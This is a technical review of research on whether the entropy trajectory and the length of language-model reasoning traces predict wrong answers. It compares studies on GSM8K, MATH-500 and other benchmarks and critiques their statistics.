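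The table shows two invented traces. A split of 2-1-1-1 means that two completions agree and the other three all give different answers.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total drop | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, answers | 2-1-1-1 | 3-1-1 | 4-1 | 5-0 | | |
| Trace A, entropy | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Trace B, answers | 3-1-1 | 4-1 | 3-2 | 5-0 | | |
| Trace B, entropy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

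Both traces end with five identical answers, so their final entropy is the same. Only trace A is monotone, because the entropy of trace B rises from 0.50 to 0.67 at the third step.

Zhao ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GSM8K, monotone traces were right 93.2% of the time and non-monotone traces 81.7% of the time. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. Accuracy also fell with each further violation. On MATH-500, it was 43.4% with one violation, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

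Zhao also claims that the shape of the entropy trajectory predicts correctness, while the size of its changes does not. In a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems, the total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had a correlation of only −0.06 with correctness. Among traces with at least one violation, the correlation between the size of the largest rise and correctness was −0.02. Zhao's explanation is that some traces converge quickly on a wrong answer, which produces a large drop.

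The evidence is weaker for the part of this claim about the total drop, because Zhao reports that correlation only for the pilot. The pilot was also unusual, because the model solved 63.0% of its 300 problems but about 89.5% of the full test set. Accuracy on a random sample of that size should be within a few points of accuracy on the full set. The accuracy gap between monotone and other traces was 21.9 points in the pilot, but between 5.2 and 13.8 points when Zhao repeated the test with three other random seeds.

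### A preregistered reproduction

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, registered hypotheses and success criteria before testing the method on both complete test sets. Cochran tested the two models that Zhao had used (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

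Cochran used the same number of completions and the same tolerance as Zhao, but their setups differed in seven other ways. Cochran generated the traces at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.1, allowed 600 tokens instead of 512, cut the traces at blank lines instead of step markers, and used at most eight steps, whereas Zhao reports no limit. They also used different software to run the models and different rules for extracting answers on MATH-500. Cochran scored the most common of the last five sampled answers, while Zhao seems to have scored the answer in the trace itself.

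| Model | Test | Monotone traces | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 56.3% | +9.6 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 14.6% | +27.5 | +0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 69.3% | +20.7 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 30.2% | +7.5 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 51.1% | +21.9 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 15.7% | +21.9 | +0.37 |
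| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1.3% | +48.9 | +0.46 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 0.6% | +10.0 | +0.38 |

The result for shape replicates. Monotone traces were more accurate in all six combinations of an ordinary model and a test, and every confidence interval for the accuracy gap excludes zero. For Qwen, the gaps are close to Zhao's 11.5 and 33.3 points. Much of the procedure had changed, so the effect evidently does not depend on the details of Zhao's setup.

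Zhao's finding that the total drop in entropy is unrelated to correctness does not generalize. Cochran had registered a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 as the criterion for "no relation", and only Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K met it. Zhao's result was for Qwen on GSM8K, so Cochran's results don't directly contradict it. But on MATH-500, Qwen's total drop predicted correctness quite well.

The number of violations was the most reliable measure of shape. It correlated negatively with correctness in all eight combinations, between −0.11 and −0.34. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% with no violations to 47.1% with three or more. The size of the largest rise again correlated only weakly with correctness, no stronger than −0.14.

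Cochran then checked whether the procedure could have produced some of these results. Truncation was the most obvious possible cause, because 36% of Qwen's traces on MATH-500 reached the 600-token limit. A trace cut off before it reaches an answer has high final entropy and a small total drop. Such traces also tend to come from hard problems, so truncation could have produced the correlation of 0.41. But when Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, only 3.2% of traces reached it and the correlation did not fall (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.57). At Zhao's limit of 512 tokens, 45% of Qwen's traces would have been incomplete in Cochran's setup.

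The rule for cutting traces into steps caused more trouble, because the prompt asked for each step on its own line but the program looked for blank lines. Mistral often followed the prompt literally, so the program read a whole solution as a single step, and Cochran had to exclude 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems. Mistral's remaining GSM8K traces had a median of only three measurements. A trajectory with three points has two chances to rise, which is one reason so many of Mistral's traces count as monotone. The share of monotone traces therefore can't be compared between models.

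The monotone test picked out only 17 of the reasoning model's 1,319 traces on GSM8K and 3 of its 500 on MATH-500, so the accuracy gaps in the last two rows of the table mean very little. The model's traces were long, usually close to the maximum number of steps, so entropy had many chances to rise. The number of violations still predicted errors, though weakly.

The model's measured accuracy on GSM8K was also only 34%, far below what it can do. Cochran attributes this to the 600-token limit. However, in a sample of 50 problems, only 18% of its GSM8K traces reached that limit, so the 150-token limit on completions probably lowered accuracy too. The program takes the last number in a GSM8K completion as the answer, and that number may be an intermediate result if the completion stops early. These problems make the reasoning model's results the least trustworthy in the study.

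### What a rise means with five samples

Zhao tried tolerances from 0 to 0.10 in the pilot, and the accuracy gap stayed at exactly 21.9 points. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this, so it is little evidence of robustness. Five answers can split in only seven ways, which give entropies of 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61 nats. The closest two values, from splits of 3-1-1 and 2-2-1, are 0.105 apart, so any rise is at least 0.105 and every tolerance below that gives the same result.

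The argument is exact only if all five completions contain a readable answer. Otherwise, entropy can take 13 values, and the closest two are 0.015 apart (a 2-1-1 split of four answers and a 2-2-1 split of five). But only 1.9% of the 9,487 rises in Cochran's data were 0.10 or smaller, and varying the tolerance within this range changed the accuracy gaps by less than two points.

A more serious problem with so few samples is that measured entropy can rise even when the model's answer probabilities haven't changed. If the model would give one answer 80% of the time and another 20% throughout a trace, five completions would split 5-0 with probability 0.328, 4-1 with probability 0.416 and 3-2 with probability 0.256. Each measurement would then have a 0.33 chance of being higher than the one before, and a series of five measurements would have only a 9% chance of being monotone. If the model would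 always give the same answer, every measurement would be zero and the trace would always be monotone.

The number of violations therefore grows with the number of steps at which the model is uncertain, even if its uncertainty never increases. This could explain why the number of violations predicts errors but their size does not, and why long traces are rarely monotone. It would also mean that the "shape" is partly a noisy measure of how high the entropy was and for how long.

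Some of the data fit this explanation. In Zhao's pilot, the share of monotone traces fell from 84% with three completions per step to 70% with ten. Zhao attributes the drop to more samples detecting more violations, but more samples also make ties rarer, so chance produces more rises. Cochran ran Qwen on MATH-500 twice, with different token limits, and the trace's classification as monotone or not was the same in both runs for 83% of problems. Since about 85% of traces in each run were not monotone, two unrelated classifications would have matched on 75%.

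Many more completions per step would separate real rises in entropy from chance ones. Cochran planned runs with 10 and 20 completions but did not carry them out.

### Falling entropy and the right answer

Even a real fall in answer entropy shows only that the model is settling on an answer, which may be wrong. If a model moves from an even split between a right and a wrong answer to 95% for the wrong one, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, while its chance of answering correctly drops from 50% to 5%.

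Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state that falling entropy is a good sign only if steps that lower the answer entropy also raise the probability of the correct answer, on average. They argue that ordinary next-token training does not ensure this, because it rewards predictable text whether or not the text leads to a correct answer. Training on correct solutions, or with rewards for correct answers, should help.

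To check this, they measured the correlation between the answer entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer along each trace. A positive value means the correct answer became more probable as entropy fell. On GSM8K, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.32 before instruction training and +0.76 after. It also rose with instruction training in the other model pairs on that test, though only slightly for the Qwen models.

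On competition algebra, the average was negative for nine of the 16 models. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it was +0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on algebra. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that the link weakens when problems are too hard for the model.

Some of this pattern follows from accuracy alone. When a trace settles on a wrong answer, entropy falls and the correct answer becomes less probable, which gives a negative correlation, so a model that gets most problems wrong will tend to have a low average correlation. The results are still a reason for caution in treating falling entropy as a sign of success, because it is least reliable on the problems where errors are most common.

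### Token entropy along the trace

Token entropy doesn't require repeated completions, and it gives a value for every token instead of every step. Grünefeld and colleagues used it in their "uncertainty trace profile". At each token, they measured the entropy, p(1 − p), and how sensitive p is to small changes in the model's weights, where p is the probability of the chosen token. They applied the same three measures to the model's eventual answer, which made six series per trace.

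They then reduced each series to five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to the series, and how well that line fits. They trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from the resulting 30 numbers and tested it on traces not used in training. They used five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, GSM8K and ProntoQA, the latter a set of small logic problems.

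The main baseline was Self-Certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages this over the trace. The table gives the AUROC of both methods.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
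| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, the profile predicts errors fairly well for every model, but on ProntoQA it is close to chance for two of them. The profile has an advantage in the comparison with Self-Certainty because it was trained on labelled answers to the same test, while Self-Certainty is a single number that requires no training. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the profile also beat a trained method that examines the model's internal computation, which scored 0.702.

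In most cases, the series for the next token predicted errors better than those for the eventual answer. On GSM8K, the five numbers from token entropy alone gave an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79, so the other series added a modest amount.

These results may reflect the level of entropy rather than the shape of its trajectory, because three of the five numbers in each series are averages. Wrong traces had higher token entropy than right ones at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, so a classifier could do well without the slope. The slope is also nearly redundant, because the difference between the last and first averages already shows how far the series fell. Grünefeld and colleagues found that the slope and the quality of fit got more weight in the regression as the traces got longer, but weights are a poor guide to what each predictor contributes when predictors overlap this much.

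The differences in shape were also inconsistent. On most measures, uncertainty fell less in incorrect traces than in correct ones, although the paper's discussion section reports the opposite. A straight line fit the correct traces better in Llama 3.1 but the incorrect traces better in the reasoning models.

The profile reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. This suggests that errors can be detected before the model finishes, although 300 tokens may be most of a GSM8K trace. Zhao's Qwen model averaged 235 tokens on the same kind of problem. An early warning would be more valuable for reasoning models, which write much more.

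Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared simpler summaries of token entropy in *REWIND*. They sampled 20 responses to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed the empty ones, and ranked the remaining 9,951 by three statistics.

| Statistic of token entropy | Average, right responses | Average, wrong responses | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the response | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 (0.731–0.760) |
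| Largest jump between neighbouring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 (0.711–0.736) |
| Highest value | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 (0.660–0.694) |

The mean did best, though it doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. The largest jump does depend on order, but it uses only two tokens out of hundreds. The largest jump and the highest value tend to increase with response length, because a longer response has more chances to produce an extreme value.

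Ding and colleagues also compared right and wrong responses to the same problem. On 88% of the 463 problems where the model gave both, the wrong responses had higher mean entropy. This is stronger within-problem evidence than most studies provide, but it compares averages over several responses. If every problem had ten right and ten wrong responses with normally distributed entropies, 88% for the averages would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.64 for single responses. Zhou and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.532 for token entropy in their reasoning models.

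The strongest claim for the path comes from Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*. Their score counts two kinds of spike in token entropy. A "burst" is a place where entropy is much higher than it was a fixed number of tokens earlier, and a "rebound" is a token whose entropy is well above the lowest value so far. The score is

EDIS = ½ · (bursts + rebounds) · (1 + variance of the token entropy)

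Across 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to four mathematics tests, the score had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that how confidence develops matters more than its average.

The score captures less of the path than this suggests, because the rebound count is little more than the number of high-entropy tokens. Most traces soon contain a nearly certain token, such as the second half of a word, which brings the lowest entropy so far close to zero. After that, every token with entropy above the threshold counts as a rebound, whatever came before it.

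The score also sums spikes, while mean entropy divides by the number of tokens, so a long response will usually score higher than a short one of the same quality. Some of the score's advantage over mean entropy may therefore come from trace length, a problem that also affects measures of token confidence over a sliding window. The four tests range from grade-school problems to a hard competition, and a score that increases with length would help to tell the tests apart.

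Smaller pieces of the trajectory give weaker results. *InfoDensity* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, tested whether the change in token entropy at a single step shows that the step is correct. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Averaged over many traces, though, entropy fell further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. *ERR+* (2026) found a similar difference between average curves. Two averages can differ clearly even when the individual traces overlap too much for useful predictions.

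The direction of the difference can also change. In *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026), correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, had higher token entropy than wrong ones throughout the trace. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran one Gemma model on questions with images, both alone and with several agent programs that let it call tools. Wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones with one program, but many wrong runs were long and had low entropy with another program and when the model ran alone. A threshold that works for text-only mathematics may therefore fail in another setting, or even flag correct answers instead of wrong ones.

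### How much the path adds to the end point

Cochran's data allow a direct comparison between the course of answer entropy through a trace and its final value, which is computed from the last five completions alone. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

| Model and test | Monotone or not | Number of violations | Total drop | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.486 | 0.606 |
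| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.668 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.589 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.730 | 0.774 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.779 | 0.812 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.786 |

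Final entropy beats the monotone test in all eight rows. The comparison is partly unfair, because a measure with only two values cannot rank the traces within each group. Qwen's monotone traces on MATH-500 were right 74% of the time, but they made up only 15% of the total, and the test cannot rank the other 85%. The number of violations can take more values, so this limits it less, but final entropy still beats it in seven rows. The exception is Qwen on GSM8K, the combination closest to Zhao's.

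The table also helps explain the confusing results for the total drop, which is the first entropy minus the final one. In every row, including the first entropy makes the prediction worse than using the final entropy alone. A high first entropy probably indicates a hard problem, but it also leaves more room for a large drop. On GSM8K, these effects roughly cancel out for Qwen and Mistral. On MATH-500, the final entropy is informative enough to make the total drop look useful too.

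Part of the advantage of final entropy comes from how Cochran scored the answers. Cochran scored the most common answer among the last five completions and computed the final entropy from the same five. If all five agree by luck, the entropy is low and the scored answer also benefits from that agreement. Cochran tested this on 100 MATH-500 problems with Qwen by scoring the trace's own answer instead. The AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.698 for final entropy and stayed at 0.660 for the number of violations. The remaining lead of 0.038 is too small to be reliable with 100 problems.

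The right score depends on which answer one uses. If one takes a vote among the last five completions, their entropy is a reasonable measure of confidence, but this is close to self-consistency and has little to do with the trace's dynamics. If one uses the answer in the trace, the path of the entropy and its final value may predict errors about equally well.

Two measures that perform equally well can still complement each other, so a better test is whether the path improves prediction once the final entropy is known. Cochran fitted a regression on final entropy, the monotone test and the number of measurements in the trace. A one-standard-deviation decrease in final entropy multiplied the odds of a right answer by between 1.7 and 4.2. The corresponding factor for the monotone test was at most 1.6, and in some cases slightly below 1. Zhao's earlier regression on the 300-problem pilot gave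 the opposite result, with a factor of 1.4 for the monotone test and almost no effect of final entropy.

Using the end point along with the path has clearer benefits. Cochran trained a filter on the number of violations and the share of the last five completions that agreed, then set it to accept as many answers as the monotone test. For Qwen, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the monotone test on GSM8K and 15.5 points lower on MATH-500.

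No comparably clean test exists for token entropy, because Grünefeld and colleagues' profile mixes the slope with the final level, and Zhu and colleagues' spike score mixes the path with length. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions earlier work that found a trace's token entropies uninformative and instead used the entropy at the first token of the answer.

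Tracking answer entropy through the trace seems to predict errors slightly better than the final entropy alone in some settings, and no better in others. It also takes more compute, since Zhao's trajectories need about 25 completions per problem and the final entropy needs five. Zhao hoped to reduce this number by stopping early, after finding in the pilot that the first two changes in entropy gave 76% of the full accuracy gap. In Cochran's runs with the same model, they gave 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500, so most of the information on hard problems came later in the trace.

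## Are answers reached by longer reasoning less reliable?

In most of the models and tests researchers have examined, answers that follow a long reasoning trace are wrong more often than answers that follow a short one. Trace length is also the easiest process signal to measure, since it only requires generating one answer and counting the length of its trace. But the link between length and error is much stronger on some kinds of question than on others, and researchers disagree about whether reasoning training creates it.

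### Length compared with stated confidence

Devic and colleagues make the most detailed case for trace length as a sign of uncertainty. They tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six descend from Qwen2.5, so the researchers could compare them with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which included trivia, medical exams, graduate-level multiple choice, and a task of guessing from census details whether a person's income was above a threshold. They asked the models for their confidence in three ways: as a phrase such as "highly likely", as a number from 0 to 100, or as a number after listing five guesses.

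The table gives the AUROC of each signal, averaged over the datasets and prompts.

| Model | Verbalized confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (32B, ordinary) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT (32B) | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 (32B) | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 (32B) | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill (32B) | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
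| Qwen2.5-Instruct (7B, ordinary) | 0.614 | 0.566 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron (7B) | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.649 |

On average, trace length scores within three points (0.03) of verbalized confidence in the reasoning models and five to eight points lower in the ordinary models. The gap varies with the prompt. For R1-Distill, length scored 1.8 points higher than verbalized confidence when the model stated its confidence as a phrase, but 5.8 points lower when the model first listed five guesses.

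Devic and colleagues combined the two signals by rescaling each to the same average and spread within a dataset and then adding them, with longer traces counting against an answer. The sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of 32B reasoning model, dataset and prompt, so they contain partly different information. The rescaling requires a batch of answers from the same dataset, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

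Length was almost as predictive when the prompt asked three of the 32B models only for an answer, not for their confidence. Its average AUROC fell by at most half a point. However, the main experiments limited responses to 4,096 tokens. A response that reaches the limit is long and probably has no final answer, which would make length look like a better predictor than it is. The paper does not report how often this happened.

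### Forking tokens as an explanation

Devic and colleagues argue that length predicts errors largely because longer traces contain more forking tokens, which they identified by entropy rather than by meaning. For each dataset, they took every token that appeared in at least 20 responses, averaged the model's token entropy over the positions where it appeared, and kept the 50 tokens with the highest averages. For Skywork-OR1, the top 50 across all datasets included "Could", "Probably", "wait" and "maybe".

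In two reasoning models, OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1, the number of forking tokens in a trace had a median rank correlation of well over 0.8 with the trace's length. The count also predicted errors about as well as length did. Its average AUROC was 0.738 for OpenThinker2, compared with 0.728 for length, and 0.699 for Skywork-OR1, compared with 0.693. For OpenThinker2, counting only the best single token did almost as well, with an average of 0.724, and on seven of the ten datasets that token was "maybe". This score is inflated, because the best token for each dataset was picked after seeing which answers were right.

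The correlation does not show which of the two explains the other. Almost any common word appears more often in a longer text, and hedging words are mostly a proxy for length. High entropy alone does not make a token's count a good predictor. The top forking tokens of the ordinary 32B Qwen2.5 had higher average entropy than those of Skywork-OR1 (about 2.3 against 1.4), but counting them gave an AUROC of only 0.586. Perhaps forks matter in reasoning models because the model can try one branch, abandon it and return for another, so each failed branch adds text. Testing this would require following what happens after each fork.

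### Difficulty and the length bias of training

A simpler explanation is that hard questions take more steps and produce more errors. Devic and colleagues tested this by running OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had already rated for difficulty. Correct traces got longer as the rating rose, but length still separated right from wrong answers better than chance within each difficulty level.

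This means length is not only a stand-in for rated difficulty. Difficulty could still be the explanation, because two problems with the same rating can differ greatly in how hard they are for OpenThinker2. The test compared different problems rather than repeated attempts at the same one, so it couldn't exclude this.

Another possible source is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training reasoning models. It samples a group of answers to a problem and gives each an advantage A, which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. It then spreads the advantage over the answer's tokens:

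weight of each token = A / (number of tokens in the answer)

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer and −0.00025 in a 4,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer less than those of a short one. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones more. Over time, this could make wrong answers longer even if length had nothing to do with uncertainty.

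Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with each method for about 200 steps. The average AUROC of length on the ten datasets was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO, so the increase can occur without the bias that the division introduces.

The effect in this experiment is small, though. About 70% of the improvement under Dr. GRPO came from the two datasets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the other eight gained 1.25 points on average. All six reasoning models in the main study were trained on traces written by DeepSeek-R1, either directly or through a parent model. If R1's own training made its wrong answers long, the six models could have learned the same pattern from it. Only the short training run in the study avoids this problem.

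In the same run, the average lengths of right and wrong answers were a poor guide to how well length separated them. On TriviaQA, wrong answers after GRPO averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795. After Dr. GRPO, the averages were much closer, at 1,314 and 1,003, yet length ranked the answers better (0.683 against 0.643 after GRPO). The median wrong answer after GRPO had only 836 characters, so a few very long responses had raised the average.

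### Reasoning training or the type of question?

Asaad Althoubi reaches a different conclusion about training in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The study covers eight open models but only six sets of weights, because two Qwen3 models appear twice, once with the reasoning trace turned on and once with it off. This let Althoubi compare each Qwen3 model with itself. The others are two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models that Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training.

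Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses across all models. Three of the five benchmarks, MATH-500, AIME and AMC, contain math problems with open-ended answers. The other two are multiple choice. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions with ten. The limit of 32,768 tokens cut off under 1% of the responses on MATH-500. Programs checked the answers by exact match, so a grader's preference for short or long answers could not create a link between length and measured accuracy.

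The table gives the AUROC of response length on MATH-500 and, in the last column, how much lower it was on the other four benchmarks pooled.

| Model | MATH-500 | Loss | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.868 | 0.129 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.838 | 0.111 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.865 | 0.111 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.854 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
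| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.897 | 0.161 | 0.736 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.857 | 0.079 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.893 | 0.180 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.929 | 0.220 | 0.709 |

On MATH-500, length predicts errors very well in every model. Its average AUROC is 0.872 in models with reasoning training and 0.878 in those without, and the highest value belongs to a Gemma model. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the relation would be stronger in the reasoning models, and reports that this prediction failed. Althoubi concludes that length can predict errors without reasoning training, and that the type of task explains the difference from Devic and colleagues' results. Across all eight models, the AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice, the format of most of Devic and colleagues' datasets.

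Both results can be right if response length predicts errors only when it varies enough between questions. Even without reasoning training, a model writes out its working on competition problems, so hard problems produce long responses. It answers trivia questions almost at once. On TriviaQA, the ordinary 32B Qwen2.5's right answers averaged 755 characters and its wrong ones 886. For the reasoning-trained Skywork-OR1, the figures were 2,666 and 4,601. On this account, reasoning training makes a model write at length about questions it would otherwise have answered briefly, so length varies enough to help predict which answers are wrong.

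Devic and colleagues' tables contain some further support for this. When the prompt told the ordinary 32B model to list up to five guesses, the AUROC of length on TriviaQA rose from 0.608 to 0.759 without any training. The prompt allowed fewer guesses when there were fewer possible answers, so length may partly have reflected how many candidates the model came up with.

The last column of the table suggests that Althoubi's conclusion needs qualifying. Outside MATH-500, all four models that were reasoning score higher than all four that were not, by three points on average. This gap might even be somewhat too small, because the Gemma models sometimes gave long responses whose answer matched none of the options. These were counted as wrong, which makes length look like a better signal for Gemma. The column mixes mathematics with multiple choice, so it can't show how much reasoning adds on either,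 but it is consistent with a modest effect of reasoning on top of a large effect of the task.

In Devic and colleagues' data, length's scores also vary between multiple-choice benchmarks, so question format alone can't explain the differences. Across their four 32B reasoning models, length scored 0.73 to 0.82 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, but only 0.55 to 0.64 on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level material.

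### Several attempts at the same problem

Nearly all of these figures come from comparing responses to different problems. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) compared responses to the same problem, using two small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and dropped the problems where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. For each remaining problem, it compared the average length of the right responses with that of the wrong ones.

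Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer in the smaller model and 5,910 tokens longer in the larger one. These gaps are large, given that the larger model's responses averaged 5,034 tokens on one of the five sources of problems and 7,414 on another. Failed traces were also longer in Han-yu Wang's study of visual puzzles, but that study lacked the repeated attempts included in this comparison.

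We can't tell from the gaps how often a wrong attempt is longer than a right one, because a few runaway responses could account for much of them. In one example from the paper, the 1.5B model's text degenerated into strings of "Wait" and stray words under a limit of 16,000 tokens. If such long, wrong responses are common, length is good for detecting breakdowns but may be poor for ranking the other attempts.

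Yi and colleagues then trained the models to write less, which helps to show whether long reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them. One version of the 1.5B model gave 79% shorter responses on mathematics while its accuracy rose slightly, so much of the original text was unnecessary for solving the problems. The same version did worse on two of three programming tests.

### Where the relation bends

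In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether accuracy falls steadily as reasoning traces get longer, using 150 problems from MATH-500. They sampled three traces per problem from each of four models and sorted each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group, from the shortest traces (1) to the longest (10).

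| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 62 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84 | 71 | 91 | 84 | 87 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 51 | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 | 84 | 80 | 93 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93 | 100 | 89 | 78 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 76 | 69 | 84 |

For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rises at first as traces get longer, stays fairly level, and then drops sharply in the longest fifth. The drop is clear, but the rise, from 36 correct answers out of 45 in the shortest fifth to 42 out of 45 in the middle fifth, could be due to chance. For the two DeepSeek models, length signals unreliable answers mainly in the very longest traces.

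Length is a weaker signal in QwQ and Qwen3 than in R1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek-R1, but it still has some value. The counts imply an AUROC of roughly 0.70 for R1-Distill-7B, 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.63 for Qwen3 and 0.60 for QwQ. Zhai and colleagues describe the relation as weaker for QwQ and essentially absent for Qwen3. The claim about Qwen3 is too strong, because its accuracy falls from 94% in the three shortest groups to 72% in groups 7 to 9, before recovering in the last.

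They suggest that QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces whether or not they need them. To test how much of a correct trace a model needs, they cut the trace off after each step and forced the model to answer. For QwQ and Qwen3, the first step was enough in at least half of the correct traces, although these averaged 46 and 62 steps respectively. Most of such a trace is rechecking and rephrasing after the model could already have given the right answer. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of how long the model took to reach its answer.

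Zhai and colleagues, like Wang, attribute long reasoning to training that doesn't penalize using more tokens. They prove that, in a simple mathematical model of such training, no policy that stops after a finite time on average is optimal. In practice, the token limit ends reasoning that the reward doesn't discourage.

These AUROCs are well below Althoubi's for the same benchmark, possibly because of oddities in the data. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B got only about 80% of the answers right, whereas Althoubi's two Qwen3 models got 96% with reasoning on. Some answers may have been counted as wrong only because the trace was cut off or the grading was too strict. The paper also gives a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 8,898 words in Qwen3-30B's longest group.

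The relation also weakens on difficult multiple-choice questions, partly because models guess. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and lucky guesses take no less reasoning than unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates the best AUROC that any signal could reach if a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. This maximum is 0.735 for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, where the model got 39% of its usable answers right. On MMLU-Pro, the maximum is at least 0.98 for every model, so guessing explains very little there.

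Verbalized confidence has similar trouble with such questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured it in five reasoning models and found an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on AIME, 0.74 to 0.80 on GPQA-Diamond and only 0.63 to 0.67 on SuperGPQA. The paper also found that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning, so verbalized confidence and reasoning length may often fail together.

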